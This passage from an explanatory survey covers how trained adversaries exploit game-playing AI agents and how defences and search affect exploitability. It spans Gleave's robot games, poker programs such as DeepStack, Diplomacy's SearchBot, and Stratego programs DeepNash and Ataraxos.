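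Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner now won 99 per cent of games against the same adversary. Hiding the ordinary blocker in the same way raised the blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent. So the adversary had won because seeing its position led the runner to move badly, not because it physically stopped the runner.

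Unfamiliar input alone did not have this effect. Opponents that moved randomly or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, although they won up to half in the penalty shootout. The adversary had to find the particular positions the victim handled badly. It also produced activations in the victim's network that were even less typical of normal play than those from random movement.

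The attack was much less effective in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the adversary can control only 15 of the numbers in the victim's input, instead of 24. Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Retraining the robots

Retraining the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a runner retrained only against the adversary lost the ability to beat the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents helped, though the ordinary blocker still won 57 per cent of games, up from 48 per cent before retraining.

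Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, but they lay where they could physically trip the runner, so they relied less on confusing it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that training against many adversaries might work better.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that Guo and colleagues (2021) later exploited the same robots and agents in StarCraft II. Guo and colleagues then retrained the victims against adversaries from their stronger attack. This protected the victims against weaker attacks, but the retrained victims were not attacked again. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents another attack, which uses large language models and identifies critical states.

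### Training against a population

Czempin and Gleave tested whether training against a wider range of opponents would prevent new attacks. They trained a victim against n opponents that differed only in their random starting parameters, while those opponents also trained against the victim. They then froze the victim and trained new adversaries against it.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. A victim trained by self-play for 25 million timesteps lost on average to an adversary trained for fewer than 15 million. When the victim had trained against 80 opponents, an adversary needed almost twice as long to start winning. But this defence took 81 times as much training, because the victim and its 80 opponents each had to train for 25 million timesteps.

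Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against the self-play victims, the adversaries' average results got worse after about 20 million timesteps, probably because their training was unstable. Some self-play victims were also robust without any defence. Population training therefore delayed the first successful attack but did not make the victims safer against an attacker with plenty of time.

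The defence worked better in Simple Push, where one player tries to approach a target whose location only the other player knows. The basic game was so simple that the attack failed. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game, so a perfect player would ignore them. With 50 possible messages, adversaries could exploit a self-play victim.

Training the victim against just two opponents removed most of this weakness, and adding more made no clear difference. An adversary then had to train for at least as long as the victim to do better than the victim's training opponents. Even after training twice as long, it had only a small advantage.

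Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation is often acceptable, because a defender may have more computing power than an attacker and can limit how often outsiders play against the system. That limit would not help much once an attacker has a copy of the program. They expect the number of opponents needed to depend more on how many distinct strategies a game allows than on how much information each player sees, but two small games are too few to test this.

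## Poker, Diplomacy and Stratego, where worst-case play is the aim

AlphaStar's developers added exploiters to its training to make the policy harder to beat. Researchers working on poker and Stratego usually start from the worst case and look for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. When players have hidden information or move at the same time, such a strategy usually has to be random. An opponent can then exploit a policy that chooses moves with the wrong frequencies, even if none of those moves is a blunder.

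### A bluffing example

Alice and Bob have 100 chips in the pot. Alice is equally likely to hold a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only she knows which. She can check, which gives the pot to the better hand, or bet another 100 chips. If she bets, Bob can fold and give her the pot, or call by matching her bet. Alice always bets her strong hand, and she bluffs with her weak hand with probability b.

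If Bob always folds to a bet, Alice wins 50 + 50b chips on average. If he always calls, she wins 100 − 50b. Alice's worst case is the smaller of these two amounts. It is largest at b = 1/2, where she wins at least 75 chips on average. If she never bluffs or always bluffs, her worst case is only 50, so both strategies have an exploitability of 25 chips.

If Bob calls half the time, a bluff wins 100 chips as often as it loses 100, so it is worth the same as checking and neither is a blunder. Alice averages 75 chips against this Bob whatever b is, so her results over a long match would not reveal that she never bluffs. To expose the habit, an opponent has to notice it and fold to every bet.

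A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to actions. Two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, as when b = 1/2 and Bob calls half the time. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

Greedy play can therefore do harm in poker, although in Go always taking the most probable move removes small chances of a blunder. If Alice's policy bluffs 51 per cent of the time, its exploitability is half a chip. Playing it greedily makes her bluff every time, which raises the exploitability to 25 chips.

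### Poker programs that played from stored strategies

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, share up to five public ones and can bet almost any amount in each of four rounds. The game has more than 10^160 decision points. The leading programs of 2016 solved a smaller version, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they matched the real situation to the nearest one in the smaller game and looked up the stored probabilities for each action.

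Most of them computed those probabilities by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which the program repeatedly plays against itself. For every decision, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it was using. It chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 per cent. In two-player games of this kind, the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

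The stored strategies were close to equilibrium in the smaller game, but this did not make them safe in the full one. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested them with local best response (LBR), an opponent that is given a program's action probabilities but not its cards. LBR starts by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

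LBR then chooses its own action as if nobody would bet again afterwards. It values a bet as

U = f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·(d + a)]

where P is the pot, d is the amount needed to call, a is the extra amount bet, f is the chance that the program folds, and w is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is 100 chips and LBR considers betting 100, with d = 0, f = 0.6 and w = 0.2. The bet is worth 44 chips. If LBR would win 35 per cent of the time by checking, checking is worth 35, so it bets.

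LBR follows the rules and never sees the program's cards, so its average winnings give a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Lisý and Bowling measure these winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet at the start of the hand). A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 of these units per hand.

They tested two versions of a program called Hyperborean, along with Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition. With 97.5 per cent confidence, every program's exploitability was above 3,180 units per hand, more than four times what a player loses by always folding. In the competition, the winning margins in matches between the top three programs had been under 24 units per hand.

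Most of the weakness came from grouping hands together. The 2014 Hyperborean lost about as much when LBR used only bet sizes included in the program's smaller game. The program had to play the same way in situations that needed different actions, like a network that cannot distinguish two positions.

LBR can also miss large weaknesses because it looks only one action ahead. Against the 2014 Hyperborean, it won 574 units per hand when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the first round, but 4,675 when it had to check or call through the first two rounds. LBR's early bets had made Hyperborean fold before much money was in the pot.

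### Why search can increase exploitability

Search during play lets a program consider the actual cards and bets instead of a simplified version. But in a game with hidden information, solving the rest of the game correctly from the current situation can still produce a worse strategy. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a small game called Coin Toss.

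Player 1 sees how a coin has landed and can sell it or play. Selling earns her 50 cents on average if it is heads and costs her 50 cents if it is tails. If she plays, Player 2 guesses the side. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is correct and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

Player 2 does best by guessing heads 25 per cent of the time, which holds Player 1 to an average of zero. If the selling prices were reversed, he should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, even though the guessing stage would be the same. His best strategy depends on what Player 1 could have earned by selling, so a search that starts from the guess is missing necessary information.

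Suppose Player 2 has a poor stored strategy, or blueprint, which guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits a dollar the remaining quarter. Player 1 can earn an average of 50 cents against it by selling heads and playing tails. The simplest kind of search assumes that Player 1 also follows the blueprint, which has her play three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The coin would then be heads in 60 per cent of the games where she plays, so Player 2 always guesses heads after searching. Player 1 can now sell heads and win a dollar by playing whenever the coin is tails, which raises Player 2's exploitability from 50 to 75 cents.

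*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, by Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), gave the first method for solving parts of such a game separately with a guarantee for the whole game. The method, now called safe re-solving, adds a choice to the game that the search solves. For each hand she could hold, the opponent may play on or take what she could have won from that point against the blueprint.

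In Coin Toss, Player 1 could have won nothing with heads and 50 cents with tails. Always guessing heads would let her win a dollar with tails, so the search rejects it. If Player 2 never forfeits, he can stay within both limits by guessing heads 50 to 75 per cent of the time, which holds Player 1 to an average of 25 to 50 cents. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) states the general guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

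Safe re-solving may not improve on the blueprint, because the blueprint itself always satisfies the limits. It also rules out the best strategy in this example, which is to guess heads 25 per cent of the time. That strategy would let Player 1 win 50 cents by playing heads, which is above the limit of zero, even though she could earn the same amount by selling. Brown and Sandholm developed a method that takes alternatives such as selling into account. It was part of Libratus, the first program to defeat top humans at this form of poker.

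### DeepStack on the same test

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a poker program that re-solves the game at every decision instead of storing a complete strategy. The program tracks the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given its play so far, and a limit on what the opponent may win with each hand they could hold. It runs counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond that depth.

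The network learned from 11 million randomly generated poker situations, not from the program's own games. Moravčík and colleagues included combinations of hands that would not arise in good play, because CFR may encounter them before it reaches a solution. This avoids one of KataGo's problems, since an unusual situation does not have to occur in self-play to enter the training data.

They proved that DeepStack's exploitability would be less than

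k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is a bound on the network's error, T is the number of CFR rounds at each decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The theorem assumes that the search considers every legal action. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, going all in and two or three other bet sizes. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee, so the evidence for the actual program comes from tests.

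The table gives LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In both settings, LBR checked or called through the first two rounds:

| Program | LBR with pot-sized and all-in bets only | LBR with 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Stored strategy without grouped hands | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −383 | −775 |

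LBR lost to DeepStack in these and every other setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried. However, a single failed attack proves little. LBR lost 536 units per hand to the stored strategy without grouped hands when limited to the few bet sizes which that strategy had stored, although a full best response restricted to the same bets would have won 90. With more bet sizes, LBR beat the same strategy easily. DeepStack withstood a wider range of bets, so it is very probably much harder to exploit than the older programs, but its true exploitability is unknown.

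DeepStack also beat 33 professional players by an average of 492 units per hand over 44,852 hands. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. Of the 11 players who completed 3,000 hands, DeepStack beat ten by a statistically significant amount.

### Diplomacy with and without search

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. In the no-press version, the players cannot talk or send messages. With more than two players, even an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a good result, because the other players can work together against the one using it.

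In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) compared the same policy with and without search. They trained a network, called the blueprint, to imitate human play in 46,148 games. Their program SearchBot takes the actions to which the blueprint gives the highest probability for each player and looks for an equilibrium among them, using regrets as CFR does. It evaluates each combination of actions by having the blueprint play the next two or three rounds of movement for every player, then using the network's value output.

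Gray and colleagues tested one player against six copies of the same program. Each player receives a share of the points, so a seventh copy would average 14.3 per cent. An exploiter they trained by reinforcement learning scored at least 54 per cent against the blueprint. A simpler attacker, which searched only for its own best action and assumed that the others would follow the blueprint, scored 69.3 per cent against six blueprints but only 11.1 per cent against six SearchBots.

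SearchBot needs at least a minute per turn, too slow to train an exploiter against. Gray and colleagues instead trained a network to imitate SearchBot's games and trained the exploiter against this clone, which plays without search. The exploiter scored at least 42 per cent. The researchers think SearchBot itself is almost certainly much less exploitable than its clone, but this remains an inference. The test does show that a network can learn to copy a search's moves and still be highly exploitable when it plays without search.

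Two leading human players also looked for weaknesses. They played 35 games each against six copies of DipNet (an earlier imitation network), the blueprint and SearchBot:

| Opponents | Human players' average score |
|---|---|
| Six copies of DipNet | 39.1% |
| Six copies of the blueprint | 22.5% |
| Six copies of SearchBot | 5.7% |

The humans played SearchBot last for each of the seven countries, so they had the most practice by then. Although 35 games is a small sample, the fall from 22.5 to 5.7 per cent is strong evidence that search made the policy harder for these players to exploit. An exploiter trained on millions of games might still find weaknesses that they missed.

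Unlike a poker program, SearchBot does not need safe re-solving, because everyone can see the whole board once the players reveal their orders. But it assumes all players will follow the blueprint after the current turn, so it may overlook plans that depend on several unusual turns in a row.

### How DeepNash learns Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, one of which is a flag, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see an enemy piece's rank only when it fights. A poker opponent can hold 1,326 different hands, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, so DeepStack's method of keeping a value for every possibility is impractical in Stratego.

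*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained by self-play without tree search. When good play requires randomness, as in rock-paper-scissors, ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without settling on one. DeepNash's training method, regularised Nash dynamics, prevents this by repeating three steps.

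First, it changes the reward. If the player chooses action a and the opponent chooses b, the player's new reward is

r(a, b) − η·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η·log(μ(b)/μ_ref(b))

where π and μ are the two players' current strategies, π_ref and μ_ref are fixed reference strategies, and η sets the strength of the change. Each player now pays a penalty for using an action more often than in the reference.

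Second, both players learn under the new rewards until their strategies settle. The probability of each action changes at the rate π(a)·(Q(a) − V), where Q(a) and V are defined as for policy gradient but use the new rewards. Third, these settled strategies become the new references, and the process repeats.

Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this on matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. With references of 99.9 per cent heads for both players and η = 0.2, the first round settles at 89.6 per cent heads for one player and 26.3 per cent for the other. Further rounds bring both closer to 50 per cent.

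The method provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The proof assumes that action values are exact and that learning converges fully before each change of the reference strategy. Under these assumptions, the latest strategy becomes safe from exploitation, whereas in fictitious play only the average of all past strategies does.

In full Stratego, DeepNash estimates action values from sampled games, represents its strategy with a neural network, and changes the reference strategy after a fixed number of training steps. The proof does not cover these approximations. Perolat and colleagues claim that DeepNash reaches an approximate equilibrium, but they say that computing a best response in Stratego is infeasible, so they cannot measure how close it gets.

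The tests of DeepNash measured playing strength. It won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. It also won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and reached third place in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. Vincent de Boer, a co-author of the paper and former world champion, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the team used what he found to improve the program.

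### Corrections while DeepNash plays

DeepNash's network gives every legal move some probability, including obvious blunders. Perolat and colleagues warn that an opponent can make neutral waiting moves until DeepNash happens to blunder. Even a small chance of a blunder on each move adds up, because a game can last up to 2,000 moves.

To avoid this, DeepNash discards every move with a probability below 3 per cent and rescales the rest. It then rounds each remaining probability up to a multiple of 1/16, from the most likely move to the least, and stops when the total reaches 1. If a policy gives four moves 60, 37, 2 and 1 per cent, this leaves 62.5 per cent for the first and 37.5 per cent for the second. DeepNash can't always play the most probable move, because it would become predictable. The final part of training used a similar procedure.

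Some blunders were probable enough to survive this filter. Perolat and colleagues therefore added a rule that uses the value output to evaluate positions two moves ahead, under favourable assumptions about the hidden pieces. DeepNash drops a move if it still looks worse than the current position by more than a small margin. The rule affected fewer than 1.5 per cent of its turns on Gravon. It examines far less than a tree search does, but with it DeepNash does not play entirely from its policy.

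Another rule helps with memory. For example, if an unknown piece passes up a chance to attack a known marshal, the highest-ranking piece, the network receives the information that the piece is not a spy. This is based on the assumption that a spy would always attack the marshal, because that is the one piece a spy can capture.

Neither the look-ahead rule nor the memory rule significantly improved DeepNash's results against a copy of itself without them. They seemed to help only against people. This may be because a copy of the same policy rarely exploits the mistakes the rules are meant to prevent.

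### Ataraxos adds search to Stratego

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to search in Stratego without listing every arrangement of the hidden pieces. The program, Ataraxos, uses a second network to guess the opponent's pieces. It samples arrangements from this network, plays out its candidate moves under each one, and estimates each move's value. It then adjusts the policy for the current decision by one training step and chooses its move from the adjusted policy.

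Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than any other player, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Sokota and colleagues spread the games over three weeks and told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he had time to study it. This makes the match a better test of exploitability than games against strangers online, although one person has little chance of finding a rare fault in 20 games.

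The network that predicts hidden pieces was trained on Ataraxos's own games. An opponent who arranges their pieces very differently from those in these games could make its predictions wrong, the kind of mistake naive search makes in Coin Toss. Ataraxos may be less vulnerable because it adjusts its policy by only one step instead of choosing the best reply to its predictions. An attacker trained against the complete program, including its search, could test this.

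### Exact exploitability and recent results

In some games, a computer can calculate the best response exactly, which avoids the uncertainty of learned attacks. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) used five such games, all with hidden information, to compare more than 7,000 training runs. Methods based on fictitious play, CFR and double oracle (which repeatedly adds new best responses to a population of strategies) did not outperform general-purpose policy-gradient methods.

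This is evidence against the common view that self-play by policy gradient needs one of these special methods to become hard to exploit in such games. It isn't evidence against DeepNash, whose developers classify its training as a policy-gradient method. The comparison also doesn't show how well any of the methods would do in games as large as Stratego, where nobody can calculate the best response and the network has to generalise to far more situations.

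Plain policy-gradient self-play has since produced a very strong player of Generals.io, a strategy game in which much of the map is hidden. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer for seven days on four GPUs, rewarding it only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18, and it ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. People therefore had far more chances to find weaknesses in it than in AlphaStar, which played only 90 games under anonymous accounts. This record still doesn't rule out exploitable weaknesses, because KataGo had also beaten strong humans for years before a trained adversary exposed a way to defeat it.
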